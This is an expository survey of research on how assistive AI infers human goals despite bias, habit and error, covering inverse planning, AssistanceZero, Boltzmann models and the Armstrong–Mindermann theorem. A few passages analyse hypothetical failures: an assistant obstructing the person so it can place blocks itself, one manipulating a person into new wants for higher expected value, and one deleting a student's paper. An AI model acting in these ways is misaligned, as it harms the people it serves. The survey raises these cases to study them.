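Other researchers worked on larger sets of goals and richer evidence, and mostly left teaching aside. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant for chores in simulated homes, such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher, with 661 possible goals. A neural network compares the home's current state with its initial state and proposes 20 goals. A planner then predicts the person's next 15 steps for each goal. When the person does something that isn't in a goal's plan, the assistant discards that goal. When no goals are left or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 more.

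Puig and colleagues trained the network that supplies the prior on 6,000 episodes of a planning program doing chores alone. The policy also comes from the planner, so neither the prior nor the policy reflects how people do housework. The network's input seems to record what has changed in the home but not who changed it. If the assistant puts a plate in the wrong place, the plate's position could therefore count as evidence that it belongs there, a problem similar to that of the drifting robot arm. Checking proposals against the person's own actions gives some protection.

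The assistant chooses how to help by weighing the time a step would save against its drawbacks, and by considering how many of the remaining predictions include that step. If the person has picked up forks but could be setting either of two tables, it hands over plates instead of guessing which table. It also puts things back if it finds that the person doesn't need them. According to *MindZero* (2026), an assistant can offer little help if it waits too long, but if it commits too early, it may work towards the wrong goal and have to change course.

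NOPA saved more time than the other methods that had to infer the goal. Puig and colleagues tested three of the methods with ten human participants, and the ranking of those three stayed the same. The researchers assigned the goals, as in Fern and colleagues' games, so the study did not test the prior. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) points out that the true goal must also be among those the robot considers.

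People can also ask for help, though they often leave out details. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) studies puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors and might ask for "the red key" when there are several. The assistant assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, carries out their own part and asks the assistant to do something from its part. It starts with a uniform prior over goals. A Boltzmann model gives the probability of each action under such a plan, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to express a planned request in the words they used.

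The table shows the average probability that the assistant gave to the true goal.

| Evidence | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The average was 0.67 for 100 people who judged the gem puzzles, and their answers correlated closely with the assistant's. But these people were onlookers, and nobody in the study received help. The researchers wrote the problems themselves and used a simulated person to measure the time saved. This simulated person followed a joint plan, as the assistant assumed a person would.

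Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also found that an assistant can mislead itself by treating its own behaviour as part of the joint plan. It may infer from not having moved yet that the person's goal requires no help. They therefore update the probabilities only on what the person does and says.

### Building houses in Minecraft

In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, a person and an assistant build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one. The plan could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, which is too many for any of the methods above to list.

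A standard reinforcement learning method learned to place hardly any blocks, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which type of block belongs in each location and what the person will do next. The program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves and then trains the network on the results.

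The prior comes from a training set of houses based on the CraftAssist collection. The network learns what houses tend to look like and how to infer the rest from a person's actions, without storing the prior as a list of probabilities.

To model people's policy, or how they build, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. An experienced player assisted in half of the sessions. The researchers compared several ways to model the policy. In the table, a lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to what people did when building alone.

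| Model of the person | Prediction error | Share of the house finished in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, similar to the Boltzmann model | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloning combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that only pursued the goal built too fast and predicted people badly. Cloning predicted individual actions best but fell behind over a whole session, probably because small errors added up. Laidlaw and colleagues combined the two into a model that behaved much like a real builder and used it to train the final assistant. Because half the recordings included an assistant, the model also reflects how people act with help, though not how they might adapt to this particular assistant.

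With this simulated builder, AssistanceZero built about a quarter of each house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the experienced player reduced them only to 241, but it had just nine sessions to learn from.

In the human study, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. These results are strong evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from real people's actions, but weaker evidence about the prior, because the researchers again chose the goals.

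Laidlaw and colleagues also tried training the assistant with the standard method but rewarding it only for its own blocks, instead of using the shared reward. This made learning easier, but they warn that it could be unsafe because the assistant might have an incentive to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Settling the goal in one move

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that an assistant that doesn't expect the person to teach it can leave them unable to get what they want. In their example, a person and an assistant have already stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

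Someone who wants A and ignores the assistant will put their block at the side. Someone who wants B will do so half the time. If the prior for A is 0.2, seeing a block at the side raises the probability of A to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. B is still more likely, so the assistant puts its block on top and completes B. If the person puts their block on top instead, the assistant adds one at the side, which also makes B. The person cannot get A whatever they do, and assuming that they are more rational doesn't help. This happens whenever the prior for A is below one third.

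Lazarski and Fisac's solution is to reason three steps further than a person who ignores the assistant. The assistant imagines a naive assistant that interprets the person literally, then a person who anticipates that naive assistant, and responds to this person. If the naive assistant chooses its moves by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the person can expect these scores, where each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1:

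| The person's block | Chance that the naive assistant adds a block at the side | Expected score if the goal is A | Expected score if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the side | 34% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A person who wants B now does better to put their block on top, so a person who puts it at the side must want A. The assistant can then complete the right shape every time, given any prior that did not rule out either shape. This argument depends on the naive assistant's occasional errors. If it always made its best move, both placements would lead to B, and a person who wanted B would have no reason to prefer either.

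This works in a single round when every goal has its own signal and sending that signal does not lower the person's reward. Checking this condition takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions open to each player. A planner and the rounds of imagined reasoning produce the model of the person, and the designer supplies the prior. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only by calculation, without human participants, and left cases where two goals share a signal for future work.

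They reply to Milli and Dragan that an assistant that expects teaching gives the person more control over the outcome, even if its model of the person is inaccurate. That is true for people who know the signals. Suppose 20% of people want A and the rest want B. The literal-minded assistant always builds B, so it is right 80% of the time. If everyone behaves as though they were alone, the assistant that expects teaching is right for everyone who wants A but only half of those who want B, or 60% overall. It does better than the literal-minded assistant only if more than half of the people who want B have learned to put their block on top.

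## Modelling human error in demonstrations, from 2016

People may not send the signals an assistant expects, and even when acting alone they may not do what they themselves want. Suppose someone who wants to quit smoking gives in on 90 evenings out of 100. The Boltzmann model treats each lapse as an independent random mistake, so it can explain nine-to-one odds only if smoking is worth (ln 9)/β, or about 2.2/β, more to the person than not smoking. A lower β, which represents a more careless person, makes this difference larger. For any positive β, the model implies that the person prefers to smoke, and another hundred evenings like these would only strengthen that inference.

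*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the example of a smoker to show that a model can predict a person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong. The paper, presented at a conference in 2016, proposes modelling particular kinds of error and inferring them together with the person's preferences.

### Temptation and false beliefs

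Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person takes $100 today instead. But they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

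In the main example, two people walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but turns off into a doughnut shop just before she gets there. She has already passed up a nearer branch of the same shop, so her route is inefficient whether she wanted the doughnut shop or the café. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

The same preferences can lead to both walks. Suppose k is 1. A doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, when the regret sets in. A meal at the café is worth 3 on arrival and another 3 one step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 6 and the doughnut is worth 0.

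| Where the person is | Option | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Nearer doughnut shop | 5 | 0.24 |
| At the start | Doughnut shop by the café | 6 | 0.18 |
| At the start | Café, short route | 8 | 0.63 |
| At the start | Café, long route | 12 | 0.45 |
| Next to the second doughnut shop | Doughnut shop | 1 | 1.67 |
| Next to the second doughnut shop | Café | 3 | 1.35 |

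Economists would call Alice naive. She sets off for the café because it has the highest value at the start, and does not foresee that the doughnuts will look better once she is next to them. Beth is sophisticated, which means she predicts her own later choices. She knows that the short route would end in a doughnut worth 0.18 to her now, so she chooses the long route. If that route were closed, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop.

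To work backwards from a walk, Evans and colleagues consider every combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, random noise and type of planner on a grid of values. They multiply each combination's prior probability by the probability that such a person would take the observed route. Alice's walk suggests that she either acts almost at random or is naive and likes the café more, but not much more. With the numbers above, and its value still split evenly over two steps, the café's total value must be between about 2.3 and 7.4. If it were lower, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were higher, she would have walked past the second one.

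A false belief could also explain Beth's route. If it passes a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model links her belief to her preference, so her route is evidence that she likes noodles if she probably thought the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, the route is not evidence of how much she likes them.

Evans and colleagues also showed the walks to people. When 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café twice before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Participants without this background more often suggested a false belief or a preference for one of the shops, as the model did. In a third experiment, 50 participants saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, by Beth's long route. The model put the probability that the walker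 preferred the café at 0.59, and 54% of the participants thought so too.

That 54% has a margin of error of seven percentage points, so it is consistent with an even split and is weak evidence that people do more than take the more frequent choice as the preferred one. The walkers were also invented, so the experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble an onlooker's, but not that either are right about real people. Evans and colleagues recognise that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

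### Wrong beliefs about how things work

A person can also be mistaken about what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act almost optimally given how they think the world works. Their program takes a person's actions on tasks with known rewards and finds the beliefs about the world that best explain them. It can then use these beliefs to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown. For instance, given that the courier's only goal on certain deliveries was to be on time, the program could infer from their taking the ring road that they thought the bridge was closed.

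Watching a person do one known task is not enough to show what they believe their actions do. Suppose they want to reach a square on the right and press the "up" key. They may believe that this key moves them right, or that every key does. If they press a different key when the target is on the left, that rules out the second explanation. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. They can also have the program assume that the person imagines only outcomes that some action could really produce.

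Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as though gravity were weaker than it was. The program inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. To help, it worked out from each key press where the player expected the craft to go next, then chose the thrusters that would bring the craft closest to that point.

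Players landed successfully much more often with this help. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. But the help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land regardless of what the player believes about gravity. The improvement is good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence that the program had identified the players' real beliefs.

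Reddy and colleagues tested the inference of unknown rewards only in simulation. Their simulated person moved through a grid using keys that did not do what the person expected. Ordinary maximum entropy inference learned the wrong rewards, but it learned accurate ones when the program first inferred the person's beliefs from known tasks. A method that tried to learn the beliefs and rewards together did much worse.

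Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, try to correct a person's understanding of a situation while letting that person decide what to do. Their assistant learns how the person misreads a display, then changes the display so that the person perceives the situation correctly. For example, if a pilot perceives every tilt as half its real size, the assistant displays a 10-degree tilt as 20 degrees.

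In another study with 12 people, the assistant learned a separate correction for each Lunar Lander player. It exaggerated the tilt indicator, and the players kept the craft more level. They always played without help first, so practice may explain some of the difference, though Reddy and colleagues report that performance improved sharply when the help began. In a navigation task, players had to work out where they were from descriptions of nearby objects, some of which were missing from their map. The assistant learned to mention objects that were on the map and found in only one place.

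This assistant needs to know what the person was trying to do in earlier attempts, so it asks them after each one. It does not need to infer what they are trying to do now.

### People who stop planning too soon

Even someone with accurate beliefs may not think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses similar gem puzzles, with three gems behind locked doors and keys that each work only once. One player uses a key to get closer to the blue gem without first collecting two other keys needed to reach it. The player can no longer get the gem, but an onlooker can still tell that they wanted it.

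The Boltzmann model can lead to the opposite conclusion, because opening that door is a terrible move for someone who wants the blue gem. Suppose the model gives the move a probability of 1% for such a player and 5% for someone who wants the red gem. If the two goals were equally likely before, the probability that the player wants the blue gem falls to 17%. But if 40% of players who want the blue gem would fail to look past the first door, the same move raises that probability to 89%.

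In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, a person sets a random limit on how many possible situations to consider, plans as far as that limit allows, follows the partial plan and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the person does. It extends a guess only when the person reaches the end of the plan or departs from it, so it doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance.

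In a pilot study, eight people judged the goals behind ten recorded attempts, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's and only 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's. For instance, when a player turned back to fetch a forgotten key, the Boltzmann model still favoured the wrong gem, because under that model undoing a step is a fairly likely random mistake.

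The comparison is less one-sided for accuracy. On computer-generated attempts at the gem puzzles, the planning model identified the right gem 74% of the time after a quarter of the attempt, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann model. After three quarters, the Boltzmann model was ahead, with 80% to 74%. But the researchers had given this version of the Boltzmann model the complete attempts in advance to make its calculations manageable, which would be impossible in practice. On attempts by five people, the planning model was right 79% of the time after three quarters of the attempt. The researchers did not report the Boltzmann model's accuracy on those attempts.

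Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, try to learn how much planning different people do. They describe someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. The Boltzmann model cannot explain the change if the route is no longer than before, because it considers only the value of an action and not the work of discovering that value. The method instead averages over possible budgets b:

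π(a|s) = Σ P(b) · π(a|s,b)

Suppose chess players who look one move ahead make a tempting capture 90% of the time, and those who look three moves ahead see the trap and make it 10% of the time. If a group makes the capture in 58% of these positions, it must be looking only one move ahead 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The calculation takes little compute for planning methods that improve their answer step by step, because one long run also produces the answers for every shorter run.

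In simulated mazes, this model predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. But the simulated people planned exactly as the model assumed, and the gain almost disappeared with real people. In human chess games, the model predicted 44.17% of moves when the researchers grouped players by rating. Another model, which adjusted a different part of the same search, predicted 43.77%, and simple imitation predicted 42.06%.

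Jacob and colleagues also used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and the model has to identify which one. The new model was right 84.0% of the time with speakers grouped by skill, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. It was slightly worse than the Boltzmann version with games grouped by difficulty, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

The estimated budgets may be more useful than the gain in prediction. Stronger chess players had larger budgets, as did people with more time per move, and an assistant could use such an estimate to decide who needs a hint. But every chess player in the study had the same known goal, winning, so the experiment does not show that budgets help an observer infer goals. *More Than Irrational* (2025) extends the approach to people with limited memory, who might, for example, search a folder they have already checked.

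### Habits that repeat

Many departures from the best action are habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken A for four days. If the goal is known to be reaching the office, the Boltzmann model treats each choice of A as an independent error, so it predicts B on the fifth day as confidently as on the first.

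Laidlaw and Dragan assume that the person chose a whole policy, once, and then sticks to it. A policy's prior probability depends on its expected total reward J(π):

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Each action the person takes changes the probabilities of the policies by Bayes' rule. Suppose, for example, that A and B are the only routes, and that 12% of people habitually take A and the rest take B, each keeping to their habit on 95% of days. A new person then has a 16% chance of taking A on the first day. The table compares this model with one that has the same starting probability but treats each day's choice as independent.

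| Days on which the person has taken A | Chance of A tomorrow, independent noise | Chance of A tomorrow, habits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 16% | 70% |
| 2 | 16% | 93% |
| 4 | 16% | 95% |

Fern and colleagues' assistant could also learn a repeated choice, but it kept separate counts for each state. A prior over whole policies lets an action in one state change the predictions for others. In Laidlaw and Dragan's simplest test, a simulated person carries apples around an obstacle. Once the person starts around one side, the model predicts that they will continue that way through squares they have not yet reached.

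There are far too many policies to list, so the method trains a neural network that takes the situation and a short string of random numbers as input. Each string produces a different policy. Training rewards the network for variety as well as for policies that do well, so that it does not produce only the best one. In the apple task, one number came to control the direction taken to the tree, and another controlled the direction taken back.

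Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, in three kitchens. The Boltzmann model was no more accurate than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a behavioural cloning model trained on many recordings of other people playing in the same kitchens. The new model needed only the game's rules, its scoring and the current player's actions during a round of less than three minutes.

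They also trained assistants to cook with each kind of modelled person. The assistants trained with the new model did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, but they were tested with a program trained to imitate human play, not with people. Assistants that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not, so the improvement did not come from adapting to the individual.

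Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better inferences about rewards, and leave this for later work. They argue that a model which can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known can't infer an unknown reward. That is a strong reason to doubt the Boltzmann model in games like Overcooked, but it doesn't show that a model which predicts behaviour well will also infer rewards well. Milli and Dragan had already shown that one model can predict actions better than another and still infer goals worse. A prior over habits would predict the smoker's next cigarette very well, but the person might have the habit because they like smoking or despite wanting to stop.

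### Demonstrators of unequal skill

When several people demonstrate a task, some of them are usually better at it than others. If an observer knows who did better, it can learn to outperform all of them. *T-REX*, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns a reward function from demonstrations that someone has ranked. It trains a network to give a higher total reward to the better demonstration in each pair. If R_A and R_B are the totals for demonstrations A and B, the probability that B is better is:

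P(B better than A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose three runners cover 2, 4 and 6 metres in the same time and are ranked from worst to best in that order. A reward of 1 per metre explains the ranking well, because it gives each of the two faster runners an 88% chance of beating the next slowest. A program that maximises this reward will run as far as it can in that time, perhaps 10 metres, although nobody showed it how. Behavioural cloning would only reproduce some mixture of the three runs.

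In two of three simulated walking and running tasks, T-REX outperformed its demonstrations at every level of demonstrator skill. The method needs only the situations that resulted from the demonstrators' actions, not the actions themselves. But it relies on the trend across the ranked demonstrations continuing beyond the best one. If the faster runners also leaned further forward, a reward for leaning would fit the ranking as well as a reward for speed, and a program that maximised it might fall over.

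The extra information is the ranking, which need not come from a person comparing every pair. *SLOT-V* (2022), on robots whose movements make their goals obvious to onlookers, obtained a ranking for T-REX from scores of how clear each movement was. For the smoker, a single judgement that the ten evenings without cigarettes were better would reverse the conclusion reached with a Boltzmann model from all hundred evenings.

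*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) introduces ILEED, a method that doesn't need a ranking, only labels showing which demonstrations came from the same person. ILEED learns a good policy while estimating each person's skill. The estimate can vary with the situation, since someone may drive well on motorways but badly in towns.

Suppose three drivers each pass a junction with four exits 20 times. Anna takes exit A 18 times, Ben takes it 16 times, and Carl takes each exit five times. A program that copied all three equally would take exit A 65% of the time. If the program instead assumes that unskilled drivers choose at random, it can attribute Carl's choices to a lack of skill and learn from Anna and Ben. Its policy then takes exit A at least 90% of the time, and more often still if it treats some of Anna's other choices as errors too.

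ILEED learned better policies than ordinary imitation methods that ignored differences in skill. As with the cloned pilots, random errors are filtered out but shared ones remain. If most people make the same mistake, the one person who avoids it will look unskilled. According to the paper, its model covers only noisy actions, and its skill estimates still need checking where skill varies with the situation.

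The same idea can apply to a single person. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the fixed β with a function β(s), so that choices count for less in situations where the person is often careless. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a similar change for training language models, lowering β for comparisons that a cognitive bias is likely to have affected. This reduces the influence of unreliable judgements, but someone still has to identify them.

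### Which models predict people best

Laidlaw and Dragan showed the clearest improvement on real behaviour, and inferring planning budgets gave a much smaller gain. The difference in tasks may be part of the reason, since cooks who repeat a few movements have many chances to reveal a habit, while chess players rarely meet the same position twice after the opening.

Random noise is still useful in these models. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses the choices of 221 people who judged, in a 1995 experiment, which of two cages a sample of balls had come from. A logit model, which for two options has the same form as the Boltzmann model, fitted their answers much better than a threshold model with the same number of parameters, in which people switch answers at a fixed cutoff. The threshold model failed mainly on the easy cases.

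*Bias or Optimality?* (2025) compares two explanations of how people learn which of two options pays better. One is confirmation bias, in which people learn more from results that support their choice than from results that count against it. The other is correct Bayesian learning. Both models fitted real participants' choices fairly well, and the paper concludes that telling them apart would take further investigation. An assistant would need to know which explanation was true, because a biased learner may need to see more of the option they have given up on, while a Bayesian learner may have good reason to avoid it.

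## Whether behaviour can separate goals from errors, 2015–2026

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano argued that even unlimited data would not show whether a habit like smoking reflects a goal or a mistake. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem and thought it was still wide open.

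Christiano argues that accuracy is the wrong target for a system meant to do better than the person. A perfectly accurate model of a driver drives exactly as the driver does. To improve on the driver, the system has to know which parts of the driver's behaviour are mistakes. It can't learn this by predicting better, because a wrong division into aims and mistakes can predict behaviour just as well as the right one. Christiano also doubts that describing human mistakes by hand would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

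### Several explanations for one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this concern into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The observer knows the resulting policy, p(R), and has to work out p and R from it.

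Suppose that the bridge is open and the courier takes the ring road anyway. All of these explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for the ring road | Reward for the bridge | Better route for the courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Ring road |
| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Bridge |
| Takes the ring road whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Picks the higher reward, but believes the bridge is closed | 0 | 1 | Bridge |

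The first three rows are the theorem's standard cases: a rational planner, an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward, and a fixed planner with no reward. The last row is the kind of explanation people find natural.

More observations don't rule out the odd explanations. Suppose the courier hears on the radio that the bridge is open and uses it the next morning. The explanation in the last row predicts this, but the one in the first row also fits if the reward is 1 for taking the ring road before the broadcast and 1 for taking the bridge afterwards. In general, an observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A planner that always takes the highest immediate reward then reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. So does a planner that always takes the lowest, if every reward changes sign. Any reward function fits if the planner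 ignores it and simply reproduces what the person does.

An assistant can't avoid this problem by hedging. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, sending the courier the wrong way can lose as much as 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and any other rule has a larger expected loss under some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Everitt and colleagues for the general result that every policy has at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function.

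### Why simpler explanations don't win

When two explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour must together be almost that long, because running the planner on the reward function also reproduces the behaviour. Adding perhaps 100 bits to the program turns it into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the program would do. A planner that picks the highest immediate reward might take another 100 bits. This absurd explanation is therefore 1,000,200 bits long, and no sensible explanation can be much shorter.

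Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible explanation is longer, because it contains information that the behaviour does not. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people want would have to specify how much of each offer was due to this bias. If such details took 10,000 extra bits, a prior that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would overwhelmingly favour the absurd explanation.

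This part of the argument is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people's judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. This variation suggests that the judgements add information of their own, but it doesn't show how much.

The problem of opposite rewards remains even if the conjecture is false. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes only a few bits, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. A few bits can still matter, since a ten-bit difference changes the relative probability by a factor of about 1,000. But which explanation has the advantage may depend on the programming language, and no observation of the person can change that advantage.

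Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves absurd explanations among the simplest. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three standard cases, but an observer could still meet the requirement by using one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

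### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is compatible with people knowing what others want. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive how things ought to be from how they are without some further premise.

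The theorem allows some of the extra assumptions to be simple. In the Boltzmann formula, β multiplies the value of an action. For a single choice, changing the sign of both β and the rewards leaves every probability the same, so requiring β to be positive is enough to rule out a person who tries to do badly. Almost every method described so far requires this. A positive β doesn't account for the courier's false belief, which requires a more detailed model of the planner.

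The assumptions are easiest to justify when the possible goals are few and familiar. Fern and colleagues' folder assistant assumes that people aren't trying to avoid the folder where they stop, which seems reasonable. Christiano accepts that inference works in narrow domains, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of error is about right. He thinks it can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. An assistant can therefore avoid much of the problem by inferring only what its task requires.

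One could also assume that people make the best use of limited computation, in which case many apparent biases would be sensible shortcuts. The planning budgets in the previous section are a small step in this direction. Armstrong and Mindermann object that a general version would be extremely hard to work out, and that it would count what evolution selected for as the person's own goals.

The theorem matters more for an assistant that can change people. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one that can alter what a person does, as a manipulative advert might, and that gives some probability to the new behaviour reflecting a real preference. Suppose that serving the person's present goals is worth 8, while getting them hooked on something else is worth 100 if they truly want it and nothing if they don't. If the assistant puts the chance that they do at 10%, changing the person has an expected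 value of 10, which is more than 8, so the assistant will change them.

### Learning biases where the goal is known

Reddy and colleagues had used tasks with known goals to learn people's false beliefs. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from such tasks. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student misjudged the time, but a program that models people as impatient might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on this inference could delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

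Their program represents the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. The first version trains this network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rewards in 1,000 other tasks until the network's output matches what the demonstrator did. The second version has no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is nearly rational. It starts with a network trained to act optimally, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

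The demonstrators were simulated walkers in random mazes. Some were optimal, and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, planned around temptation, overestimated their chance of slipping, or underestimated it. Each of these six types also had a noisy version, making 12 in all. The table shows how much of the possible reward a perfect planner earned using the inferred rewards.

| How the program obtained its model of the planner | Average share of the possible reward |
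|---|---|
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann behaviour | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from optimal behaviour | 86% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, without that starting point | 3% |

The last row shows the theorem's problem in practice. This version predicted optimal walkers' moves more accurately than the version above it (72% against 64%), even after the researchers had moved the walls, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The score was the same for all 12 kinds of walker, which suggests that the network had learned not to use the rewards, much like the courier's fixed planner.

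Shah and colleagues were cautious about the better results because the neural network was a poor planner. With optimal walkers, an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour earned 98% of the reward, and the network trained on known tasks earned 87%. The exact planner also did better on all the biased walkers without noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy lost far more reward than learning the biases gained. Their figures support this only for walkers without noise. With noise, the exact planner earned as little as 9%, and its average over all 12 kinds of walker was 72%. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done much better, so the comparison doesn't show how useful learning biases is.

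The method also assumes that a person plans the same way on every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. Someone who always underestimates how long a paper will take may be good at estimating driving times.

Real tasks with known rewards are also hard to find. A researcher can tell people to land a spacecraft, but they may also care about other things, such as finishing quickly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) points out that researchers who ask people for their reward functions have to make assumptions about the biases in people's answers. If those assumptions are wrong, the researchers will also be wrong about the preferences, and the data won't correct the error.

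### Watching the same person elsewhere

Changing the environment can't identify how a person plans, because the absurd explanations fit the person's behaviour in every environment. It reveals much more about the person's goals once the observer knows how the person plans. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) assume that the person always acts optimally and that the observer can choose the environments. They distinguish differences in how we write down a reward function from differences that affect behaviour. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places motivate exactly the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so no experiment can separate them, and the observer doesn't need to.

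Experiments can find differences that affect behaviour in some environment. Suppose a student likes the library best and being at home least, so we can set their values at 1 and 0. To find the value of the café, we can offer her a choice between going there for certain and taking a gamble that leads to the library half the time and home otherwise. If she chooses the café, its value is at least 0.5, and the next gamble can lead to the library with probability 0.75. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices give the value to within 0.001. Amin and Singh prove that a logarithmic number of experiments is also enough in general, if the observer can set up any environment with the same places and actions. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

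Cao and colleagues give a similar result for people who make mistakes. Their person follows a version of the Boltzmann model with a known noise level, λ. In one environment, every policy π that gives each action some probability fits the rewards

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

for any choice of the numbers v(s), one for each state. With two places and two possible moves from each, there are four rewards to find. The student's choices supply only two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free. Observing her with a different discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, adds enough information to determine the rewards up to a constant.

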